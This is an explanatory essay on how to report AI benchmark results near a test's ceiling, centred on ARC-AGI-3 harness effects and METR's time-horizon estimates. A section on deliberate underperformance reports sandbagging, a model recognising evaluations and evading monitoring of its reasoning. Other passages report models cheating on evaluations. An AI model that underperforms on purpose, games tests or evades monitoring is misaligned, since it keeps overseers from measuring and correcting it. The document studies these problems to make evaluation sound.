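An AI result can also be a lower bound because better prompts, tools or settings might have raised it, as with the Mythos Preview results that were still improving at the token limit. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's evaluation is always a lower bound in this sense, because someone with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed it. It asks developers to publish the test conditions along with the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly treats a capability claim that omits those conditions as a claim about one testing configuration.

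A score can be a lower bound on capability for two reasons. A ceiling bound arises when the test items are too easy, and harder items can tighten it. An elicitation bound arises when the set-up limits the system's performance, which can happen at any score. A model that scores 30% with poor tools has an elicitation bound but no ceiling bound, so the tester would learn nothing new from harder items.

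#### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and goals for themselves. Its score compares the number of actions a system needs with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses (scaffolds) on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed.

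| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. The first is far enough below the ceiling to be an ordinary measurement of how well Astra plays when it has to rely on its own notes. It is also an elicitation lower bound on what the model can do with better support, and a loose one, since the second score is 37.2 points higher.

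The 99.9% is a ceiling bound on Astra's performance with the Provider Adapter, because these games left almost no room for a higher score. Although it is the best of six results, the choice of setting can hardly explain it, since the lowest is 96.7%. It is not a lower bound for Astra without the adapter's features, so a user with a simpler harness can't count on it. It also doesn't cover messier problems. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

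OpenAI had already seen the effect of the harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its own products use these settings, so it is a fair guide to what customers might get.

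A widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but much of the apparent gap came from the change of harness.

A more generous set-up can also change what the test measures. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own code, which the human participants could not do. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

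#### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes between sandbagging that arises from the model's own learned objectives and sandbagging that developers induce for research, for example by training a model to reveal an ability only when given a password. Both kinds make the score too low, so a valid lower bound remains valid. But a tester who cannot rule out sandbagging cannot use a low score to show that a model lacks an ability.

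The available checks reduce this doubt but don't remove it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning that helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The same review found many cases of cheating. This check works only if reviewers can trust the model's written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

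Researchers have also tried to recover hidden abilities by training a model further or disabling selected parts of it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had some success with further training, but warns that models that underperform unless given a password may be easier to unlock than models that deliberately underperform. The study had ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such methods would detect sandbagging.

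### What a top score supports in each situation

| Situation | Status of the lower bound | What the tester can report |
|---|---|---|
| New, private items; reviewers found no cheating; all runs disclosed | Holds | A bound for items of the same kind |
| The grader rejects some correct answers | Holds | The usual bound, which is lower than necessary |
| The system may have underperformed on purpose | Holds | The usual bound, but no claim that an ability is missing |
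| Best of a known number of settings | Holds after correction | A bound with the 5% divided by the number of settings |
| Some items leaked, and the tester knows which | Holds after correction | A bound from the clean items alone |
| Reviewers caught nearly all the cheating | Holds after correction | A bound that counts cheated runs as failures |
| A special harness produced the score | Holds only for the tested conditions | A bound for the model with that harness |
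| Success within four attempts | Holds only for the tested conditions | A bound for users who can retry and recognise success |
| All items are of one kind, such as software tasks | Holds only for the tested conditions | A bound for that kind of task |
| Frequent cheating, and reviewers may have missed much of it | No bound | The figures under each scoring rule, with the reason for doubt |
| Likely exposure, but nobody knows which items leaked | No bound on ability | The score on the fixed set, and results on new items |
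| Best of an unknown number of runs | No bound | The score, marked as a selected maximum |
| Nobody has checked whether the grader accepts wrong answers | No bound yet | The pass rate, until someone tests the grader |

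## METR's time horizons near the end of its task suite

METR's time horizons are the best-documented case of an AI test running out of difficult items. The strongest models still fail some tasks, so METR can estimate their time horizons, but the estimates increasingly depend on extrapolating a curve past the longest tasks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, METR's figures for successive Claude models rose from about five hours, with wide error bars, to "at least 16 hours".

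### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Models are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they solve.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. In the original suite, picking out the shell script from four file names took three seconds. Writing a program to convert data between formats, with only examples to show the rules, took 56 minutes. Making a trading simulation run about 30 times faster on a graphics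 processor took eight hours.

The model then tries each task several times, and METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks give a graded score, which METR converts to a pass or a fail using a threshold based on human performance. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's success rates. If *t* is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is:

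$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(\ln h - \ln t))}$$

This is the Rasch formula with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty, plus a slope β that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues point out two differences from ordinary item response models. Task difficulties come from human working times rather than other examinees' results, so testing a new model doesn't change the horizons of old ones. The slope also varies by model rather than by item, so two models' curves can cross.

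METR finds *h* and β by maximum likelihood. Each task in a family of *n* similar tasks has a weight of 1/√*n*, which stops large families from dominating. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the predicted success rate is *p*:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad t_{50} = h, \qquad t_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours if β is 1 and 45 minutes if β is 0.5.

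A 50% horizon of eight hours doesn't mean a model matches a person who works for eight hours. Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to the people who had attempted the tasks and found that these people had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think that figure is too low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on.

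### The Time Horizon 1.1 suite

According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), frontier models could already complete many of the original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. These changes raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

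| Time a skilled person needs | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Less than 8 hours | 197 |
| 8 hours to just under 16 | 26 |
| 16 to 30 hours | 5 |
| More than 30 hours | 0 |

One of the longest tasks is to fix the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the task's length at about 30 hours.

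Human times are also scarcest for the long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the length of the other 26. The success rate on the five longest tasks is uncertain because there are so few. If a model always solves half of all tasks of that length and never solves the other half, the share it solves in a random sample of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points, no matter how many times it attempts each task.

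The new suite did not keep its extra room for long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as "nearly saturated".

### How easy tasks affect the estimate for long ones

Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of one-hour tasks, 85% of four-hour tasks and 65% of 16-hour tasks, which are the longest in the suite. The 50% point lies beyond the data, so the tester has to extend the curve to find it.

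Converting the success rates to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), which are zero at a success rate of 50%, turns the formula into a straight line. The three rates become 2.94, 1.73 and 0.62. The best-fitting line falls by 1.16 each time the task length quadruples and is at 0.60 at 16 hours. It therefore reaches zero after about one more doubling, at 33 hours.

Now suppose the model succeeds on 99% of one-hour tasks, with the other two rates unchanged. The first value rises to 4.60, so the fitted line is steeper, falling by 1.99 for each quadrupling and reaching zero at 20 hours. The model has become better at one-hour tasks and no worse at anything else, but its estimated horizon has dropped by 13 hours.

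Maximum likelihood gives less weight to small differences near 100% than the straight-line fit does, so the effect is smaller with METR's method but in the same direction.

| Success on one-hour tasks | Fitting method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Straight line | 33 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 99% | Straight line | 20 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 95% | Maximum likelihood | 33 hours | 6.3 hours |
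| 99% | Maximum likelihood | 26 hours | 7.4 hours |

The 80% horizon rises, as it should when a model improves, because it lies between four and 16 hours, where there are results for both shorter and longer tasks. Only the 50% horizon depends on extending the curve past the data.

A few careless failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and push the 50% point further out, so a model can get a longer horizon because it was unreliable on short tasks. Failing an easy item could never raise a lower bound calculated from a perfect record.

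### The sensitivity study of March 2026

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much its results depended on such choices. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time and so was closest to the end of the suite. METR's corrected estimate of that horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes.

#### A penalty on steep curves

The study first explained an error that METR had corrected on 3 March. Its software had penalised steep slopes when fitting the curves (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were too long. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Before the correction, the horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours.

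#### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve also fits poorly on very short tasks, where it predicts almost certain success but models occasionally fail. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. Maximum likelihood fitting therefore produces a flatter curve, which assigns these failures a higher probability.

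METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every run of every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. This matches the invented example above.

METR also tried other curves. One version capped the predicted success rate at 99.5% to allow for occasional mistakes on easy tasks. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or averaged the success rates on tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

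To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about eight hours 20 minutes. Several other curves, including METR's standard one, predicted about equally well, so the data do not clearly favour 12 hours over eight.

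#### Public tasks

About 15% of the suite is public, and a model could have seen those tasks in training. For most models, leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by 5–10%, in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of this drop came from the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, so a handful of tasks of one type can account for almost five hours of the estimate. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The tasks are also optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at in general. METR considers the scores legitimate, so the lower figure is not a correction for leaked answers.

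Lee reports that Joel Becker of METR gave a similar warning when the estimate was still 14.5 hours. Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to something like 8 or 20 hours.

#### Errors in the task lengths

The longest tasks in the suite are probably a little shorter than their recorded lengths. If a model solves a task that takes six hours but is listed at 12, the fit counts that as solving a 12-hour task. METR tried two ways to estimate the effect.

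The simpler way was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Some models' horizons still exceeded eight hours, which suggests that the high estimates did not result from a few badly exaggerated task lengths.

The other method, SIMEX, estimates the effect of errors by adding more of them. METR added random errors to the recorded lengths, about as large as those already there, and fitted the curve again. It repeated this with 200 altered data sets at each of several error levels, measured how the horizon changed as the errors grew, and extended that trend back to zero error. The result for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original estimate.

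That figure is very uncertain. When METR added as much error as it thought the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. METR could not rule out any true correction between 0% and 60% for the strongest models.

#### The corrections together

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Every run under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
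| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for errors | 5 h 20 min |

All these results lie within METR's 95% interval for the model, which Lee gives as five to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it. METR concluded that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis, but every alternative in the table lowers the estimate. An estimate near the end of a suite can therefore be too high, so it would be a mistake to call it a lower bound because the suite lacks harder tasks.

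Other biases could make the horizons too short. METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates task lengths, and only 286 of about 460 attempts succeeded on the HCAST tasks, which formed most of the original suite. If someone gives up after ten hours, their time is censored, because the task would have taken them longer than that. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main developers writes that counting failed attempts as censored times would make the measured lengths longer. Kwa and colleagues also thought that their lengths for long tasks might be too short, which would make the horizons too short. But they warn that many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models, such as boredom or a lack of expertise in the subject. The direction of the overall error is therefore uncertain, but METR's study gives good reason to suspect that the published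 figure for Opus 4.6 was too high.

### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

METR's published results for three Claude models show the suite becoming less precise as the models approached its end.

| Model and date of the result | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 (170 tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 (228 tasks) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
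| Claude Opus 4.6, as corrected in March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

#### Claude Opus 4.5

When the upper limit of more than 20 hours attracted attention in December, METR said it did not think the limit reflected the model's real abilities, because the suite had too few long tasks to set a reliable one. Having used the model and seen its results on other tests, METR also said it would be surprised by a horizon of 20 hours or more.

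The January remeasurement supported that judgement. With twice as many long tasks, the estimate rose by only 11%, while the upper limit fell to about 12 hours and the lower limit rose by an hour. The harder tasks therefore narrowed the interval from both ends.

The change of suite affected other models more. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs, and says the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. So a model's estimated horizon depends on the suite even when the model is far from the end of it.

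#### Claude Opus 4.6

The interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide again, with an upper limit of 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task. METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6 and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With those values, the predicted success rate is still 37% on a 30-hour task and falls to 20% only at about 124 hours. The suite therefore contains almost none of the tasks that would show where the model usually fails.

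#### Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours and could not be more exact because only five of its tasks are that long. When it added the result, METR also put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

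METR's "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound on its best estimate of the time horizon. METR's fit put the 50% point at or above 16 hours, but METR chose not to publish an exact value in a range it considers unreliable, so the best estimate is censored. The true horizon could still be shorter than 16 hours. The lower limit of METR's 95% interval is 8.5 hours, meaning that only 2.5% of its resampled data sets gave a horizon below that.

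A true horizon of 12 hours would therefore be compatible with METR's interval, even though most readers would take "at least 16 hours" to rule it out. The published figure to use for a decision that requires a level the model has very probably reached is 8.5 hours.

Even that limit could be too high, because the interval accounts for the choice of tasks from the suite and the variation between runs, but not for errors in the task lengths or the shape of the curve. If length errors exaggerated the Mythos Preview result by as much as METR's calculation suggested for Opus 4.6, the limit would fall by 36%, to 5.4 hours. METR has much less data on the size of this correction than on the variation between tasks, so the 5.4 hours shows how large the problem could be and is not a better estimate.

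A model would have to solve all five of the longest tasks to support a claim of "at least 16 hours" without a fitted curve. If its true success rate on such tasks were 50%, it would solve all five 3% of the time and at least four 19% of the time, so only five successes would be significant evidence of a horizon of at least 16 hours. For a claim of "at least eight hours", the suite has 31 relevant tasks, and 21 successes would be enough. Both calculations assume that the tasks are an independent random sample and that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

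The upper limit for Mythos Preview, 55 hours, is lower than the 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Both limits are far beyond the longest task, so they depend mainly on the shape of the fitted curves. The lower limit therefore doesn't mean METR had found where the stronger model fails. METR said the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but was not precise enough for exact comparisons.

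The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted in April that wide intervals would prevent METR from showing that Mythos Preview was significantly better than Opus 4.6. The two intervals do overlap almost completely, but the overlap alone does not show that the models are equally capable. Both models faced the same tasks, and a set of tasks that is unusually easy for one model tends to be easy for the other. According to the January note, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

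METR was developing longer tasks when it published the Mythos Preview result, and Kinniment and colleagues reported updated measurements in November. In the meantime, cheating prevented METR from getting a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Marcus's objection about the 80% horizon

Some commentators concluded that Mythos Preview had broken METR's chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that this was true only at the arbitrary level of 50% success. He argued that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if a model must succeed 80% of the time, and even more at 95%. In his view, reliability is the main weakness of current AI systems, and a chart that requires only 50% success does not measure it.

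The suite still has room to measure time horizons at 80% success. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, and the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than that. The horizon would have to double almost four times to reach 16 hours. The 80% figure is also more useful for deciding what work to give a model without close supervision, though even 80% may be too low a standard. According to the January note, some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

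However, METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so results on long tasks affect it too. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 70% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. Fitting the curve by maximum likelihood gives a 50% horizon of about ten hours and an 80% horizon of 76 minutes. If the model's success rate on the 16-hour tasks rises to 60% and nothing else changes, the 50% horizon increases to 49 hours, but the 80% horizon falls by a quarter, to 57 minutes.

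In METR's results as of December 2025, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, compared with 173 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But its 80% horizon was shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, at 27 minutes compared with 32. METR explained that Opus 4.5 did comparatively well on the longer tasks, which made its curve flatter. Someone who followed only the 80% horizon would have concluded that the newer model was no better.

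Some of the apparent room at 80% also comes from the method. The change to the results on tasks under 15 minutes almost doubled the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, and correcting for errors in the task lengths raised it by about 9%. The 80% figure is therefore probably too low for the strongest models, while the 50% figure is probably too high. With more tasks, METR could fit a more flexible curve that treats the two levels separately. The January note recommends such a curve for large benchmarks but says METR's suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

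These weaknesses do not refute Marcus's main point. A test can be close to its ceiling for one question and far from it for another, and METR's suite could still show large improvements in reliability on tasks of an hour or two. But it cannot show whether a model can sometimes complete a 40-hour task, whatever success rate the tester requires, because it has no tasks that long.

Models have room to improve their 95% and 99% time horizons, but the suite can't measure that improvement. METR's formula gives Opus 4.6 a 95% horizon of about five minutes and a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but these estimates depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few failures on easy tasks. According to the January note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, more than METR has at all lengths combined. The measurement would also require that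 far fewer than 1% of those tasks be faulty. If faulty tasks kept every model's score at or below 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero, however reliable the model was.

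## Writing the result in text, tables and charts

An evaluator whose result is at a test's ceiling can publish a lower bound, a point estimate with an interval, or an explanation of why there is no number. Medical laboratories face the same choice every day, and their rules are a useful starting point.

### How laboratories report values above their range

A laboratory method is accurate only up to a certain concentration, called the upper limit of quantification. If the limit is 100 units and a patient's sample reads higher, the laboratory reports "> 100". Many home glucose meters likewise display "HI" for readings above 600 mg/dL. A patient who sees this knows enough to seek help at once, even without the exact level.

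The laboratory could guess a value from the strength of the signal, but nobody has checked how signal relates to concentration at that level. The US Food and Drug Administration advised against such guesses in its 2001 guidance on measuring drugs in biological samples. It told laboratories to extend the range with new reference samples, or to dilute the sample and measure it again. If a sample diluted tenfold reads 42, the original concentration was 420.

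Dilution can introduce errors, so the international guideline M10, which drug regulators adopted in 2022, asks laboratories to test each dilution factor at least five times on samples of known concentration. The average result must be within 15% of the true value. If a laboratory has checked dilution only up to tenfold and the diluted sample still reads above 100, it can report "> 1,000".

A very high value can also look like an ordinary one. In some antibody-based tests, an extreme concentration makes the signal fall, so a sample far above the limit might read 80. Laboratories that suspect this effect dilute the sample even though the first reading was within range. Similarly, a faulty answer key can give a flawless examinee an ordinary-looking 94%.

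Sometimes the sample itself is unsuitable. If red blood cells burst on the way to the laboratory, they release potassium, which would make a potassium reading too high. The laboratory can then withhold the result, give the reason and ask for a new sample.

AI evaluators can copy most of this, but they have no equivalent to diluting a sample that is above the measuring range. They need harder test items with known difficulties, which may take months to build, so they have a stronger reason than laboratories to extrapolate beyond their data.

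### Choosing between a bound, an estimate and no number

A lower bound is the right way to report a perfect record that has passed the checks for cheating, leaked items and lenient grading. It is enough for a reader to decide whether a system has reached a given level. However, it is a poor forecast, because anyone who assumes the system's ability is exactly at the bound will usually underestimate it.

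A point estimate is better than a lower bound when the examinee still fails a fair number of hard items. For 34 correct answers out of 40 Rasch items of difficulty 0, the maximum likelihood estimate is 1.73, with a standard error of 0.44. The six failures are good evidence against a much higher ability. Reporting only the lower bound, 0.97, would withhold useful information from anyone who needs an average or a measure of growth.

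Researchers can also check estimates against results they left out of the fit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. He used a flexible curve in place of METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. The new estimates predicted the left-out results better. The difficulty curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

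Readers can account for such differences only if the evaluator names the method. Naming it matters most near the ceiling, since METR (2026) found that its results became more sensitive to analysis choices as its suite saturated. An evaluator who publishes an estimate near the ceiling should also report the result of at least one other reasonable method. After a perfect record, it is usually better to omit the estimate, because the scoring method largely determines it.

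An evaluator is right to give no number when it can't trust the record. METR nearly did this for GPT-5.6 Sol. It published three very different time horizons, based on three ways of scoring the model's cheating, and endorsed none of them. If it had published only one, people could easily have quoted that number, and retracting it would have been hard.

A missing number needs an explanation, because readers will otherwise guess at the reason. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. In mid-2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. The page gives general reasons for gaps, such as limited capacity, but no reason for each model. Readers can't tell whether METR had not tested GPT-5.5, had not finished testing it, or had a result it did not trust.

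### What a full report contains

A full report of a ceiling result covers the following:

- **Items taken and passed.** The evaluator gives both counts, the number of tries at each item, the number of separate sources the items came from, and any items left out.
- **Items near the top.** The evaluator gives the number of items at the hardest levels and the results on those alone.
- **The ceiling.** The evaluator states the level at which the test stops separating examinees and how they found it, for example from a limit on the standard error or from the length of the longest tasks.
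- **The lower bound.** It comes with its confidence level, its method and the kind of task it applies to.
- **Elicitation.** This covers the exact version of the system, its tools and scaffold, the time and token limits, and how many runs reached those limits. It also covers every setting the evaluator tried, including those with worse results.
- **Checks on the record.** The evaluator describes how they looked for cheating, leaked items and lenient grading, what they found, and how they scored the affected runs.
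- **Any point estimate.** The evaluator labels it as dependent on the scoring model and names the model, along with any prior or cap.

Some test items are too dangerous to publish, such as questions about making pathogens more harmful. The evaluator can still publish how many hard items the test had and how difficult they were, and let an independent body examine the items.

### What reporting standards ask for

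In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts and arrived at 28 criteria. Outside readers can grade a developer's report on each criterion, giving one point for full compliance and half a point for partial compliance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three developers' reports with these criteria. The reports date from the spring of 2025, before the standard came out.

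Under STREAM, developers already report much of the list above, including the number of items, how they chose any subset, how they checked the answer key, which model version and tools they used, and how many runs they made. However, none of the 28 criteria covers the level at which the test stops measuring. The "resource ceilings" that developers report under the standard are limits on time and tokens.

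One criterion comes close, because it covers which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A score of 60% or more is some evidence that it has the skill, and means that further testing is needed. Scores of 61% and 100% therefore get the same interpretation. That is reasonable for a test designed to rule an ability out, but a reader would not learn from it that the second model had reached the maximum score.

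The criterion on uncertainty lists the standard error of the mean as an example of a suitable measure, but the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score. A developer could therefore report "100%, standard error 0" and seem to comply. A strict reader could reject this because McCaslin and colleagues ask for an "appropriate" measure, but the standard would be clearer if it required an exact interval for scores near 0% and 100%.

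Other proposals leave more to the developer's judgement. McCaslin and colleagues describe the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, also from 2025, which includes reporting a benchmark's limitations and explaining how to interpret its results. A low ceiling is a limitation, but developers will list it only if they have thought about ceilings.

Fithian's October 2026 advice is closer to what is needed for a ceiling result, though it covers only time horizons. He recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, which help show whether the measure is valid, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues included an appendix on time horizon diagnostics in METR's update the following month.

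One more criterion in STREAM would fill the gap. Developers could meet it by stating the level above which the test can't separate models, how they found that level, and whether the result reaches it. This would add little work, since developers can meet many of the existing criteria in a few sentences. McCaslin and colleagues also intend to revise the standard as evaluation methods improve.

### The 40-of-40 result, written badly and well

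Suppose a software company has tested an AI system, System A, on 40 programming tasks and it has passed them all. A bad report might read:

> System A achieved a perfect score of 100% (± 0%) on our 40-task benchmark. It has saturated the benchmark and mastered professional programming.

The "± 0%" comes from the standard error formula, which fails at 100%. "Mastered professional programming" generalizes from 40 passes to a whole profession. A reader can't tell how hard the tasks were, what tools the system had, or whether anyone checked for cheating.

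A good report of the same result might read:

> System A passed all 40 tasks, so the test was too easy to show how much more it can do. The result supports a success rate of at least 92.8% on similar tasks (one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound). The tasks are real repairs to the company's software, one from each of 40 randomly chosen projects. Each would take an experienced programmer between ten minutes and four hours. Only six take more than two hours, and on those six alone the bound is 61%. The testers ran version 2.1 of the system once on each task at its default settings, with a terminal and no internet access. No run came close to the limit of two million tokens. The testers tried no other settings and left out no results. Two engineers read the records of all 40 runs and found no cheating. The company made these repairs after the system's training data ended and has not published them.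 To check the grader, the engineers submitted 60 faulty repairs, and it rejected all of them. The testers give no point estimate of ability, because after a perfect record it would depend mainly on the scoring method.

The opening sentence gives both the result and the limit of the test, so quoting it alone will not mislead anyone. The bound for the six longest repairs is 0.05^(1/6), or 61%. It is much lower than 92.8% because it rests on only six tasks, not because the system did worse on them.

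The grader rejected all 60 faulty repairs in its check, but at 95% confidence it could still accept up to 4.9% of faulty repairs. Allowing for this lowers the main bound only from 92.8% to 92.4%, although the combined claim is then guaranteed only 90% confidence, because either bound could be wrong.

A one-line summary could read: "40 of 40 passed; success rate on similar tasks ≥ 92.8% (95%, one-sided); no tasks over four hours."

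### Signs, markers and shading

In a table, a "greater than or equal" sign marks a lower bound. An empty cell is ambiguous, so a table also needs different words for a system that nobody tested and one whose result the testers did not trust. This example uses 40 Rasch items of difficulty 0:

| System | Passed | Estimated ability | 95% lower bound (one-sided) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 40 | None | ≥ 2.55 | Ceiling reached |
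| B | 34 of 40 | 1.73 | ≥ 0.97 | Measured |
| C | 39 of 40, as graded | None | None | Tested; cheating suspected in many runs |
| D | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The ≥ sign can disappear when someone copies the table into a spreadsheet. Some programs treat "≥ 2.55" as text and leave it out of an average, and a user may delete the sign to make the calculation work. In a data file, it is safer to store 2.55 in one column and a label such as "lower bound" in another.

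A chart can show a measured value as a filled marker with an error bar and a lower bound as an open marker with an upward arrow. System B would have a filled marker at 1.73 and a 95% error bar from 0.87 to 2.60. System A would have an open marker at 2.55. The arrow's length has no meaning, so all arrows should be the same length and the caption should explain them. A note below the chart can explain why System C is absent.

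Shading marks the region above the test's ceiling, which is at an ability of about 3.6 if the testers accept a standard error of up to 1. System A's marker is below the shading, with an arrow pointing up. The marker is lower because it shows the lower bound that the record supports at 95% confidence, while the shading shows where the test becomes too imprecise. Without arrows and shading, a reader could easily mistake a flat row of systems with perfect records for a halt in progress.

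All of this has to be part of the image. Lee notes that METR's interactive chart shows the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 only when the reader moves the pointer over the model's dot. A screenshot shows the dot at 12 hours but may not show the interval.

### METR's notice and OpenAI's "saturates"

In May 2026, METR put a notice on its chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The notice gives the level at which measurements become unreliable and attributes the problem to the tasks, not to any model. The Decoder reproduced the chart and repeated the warning in its caption, which described Mythos Preview as the first model in the unreliable range.

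The word "current" is a weakness because the suite can change, and someone who finds an old copy of the chart may think the 16-hour limit still applies. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. "Unreliable" also leaves out why the test fails above 16 hours. A more durable notice would read, "Time Horizon 1.1 has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so it cannot give exact values above that level."

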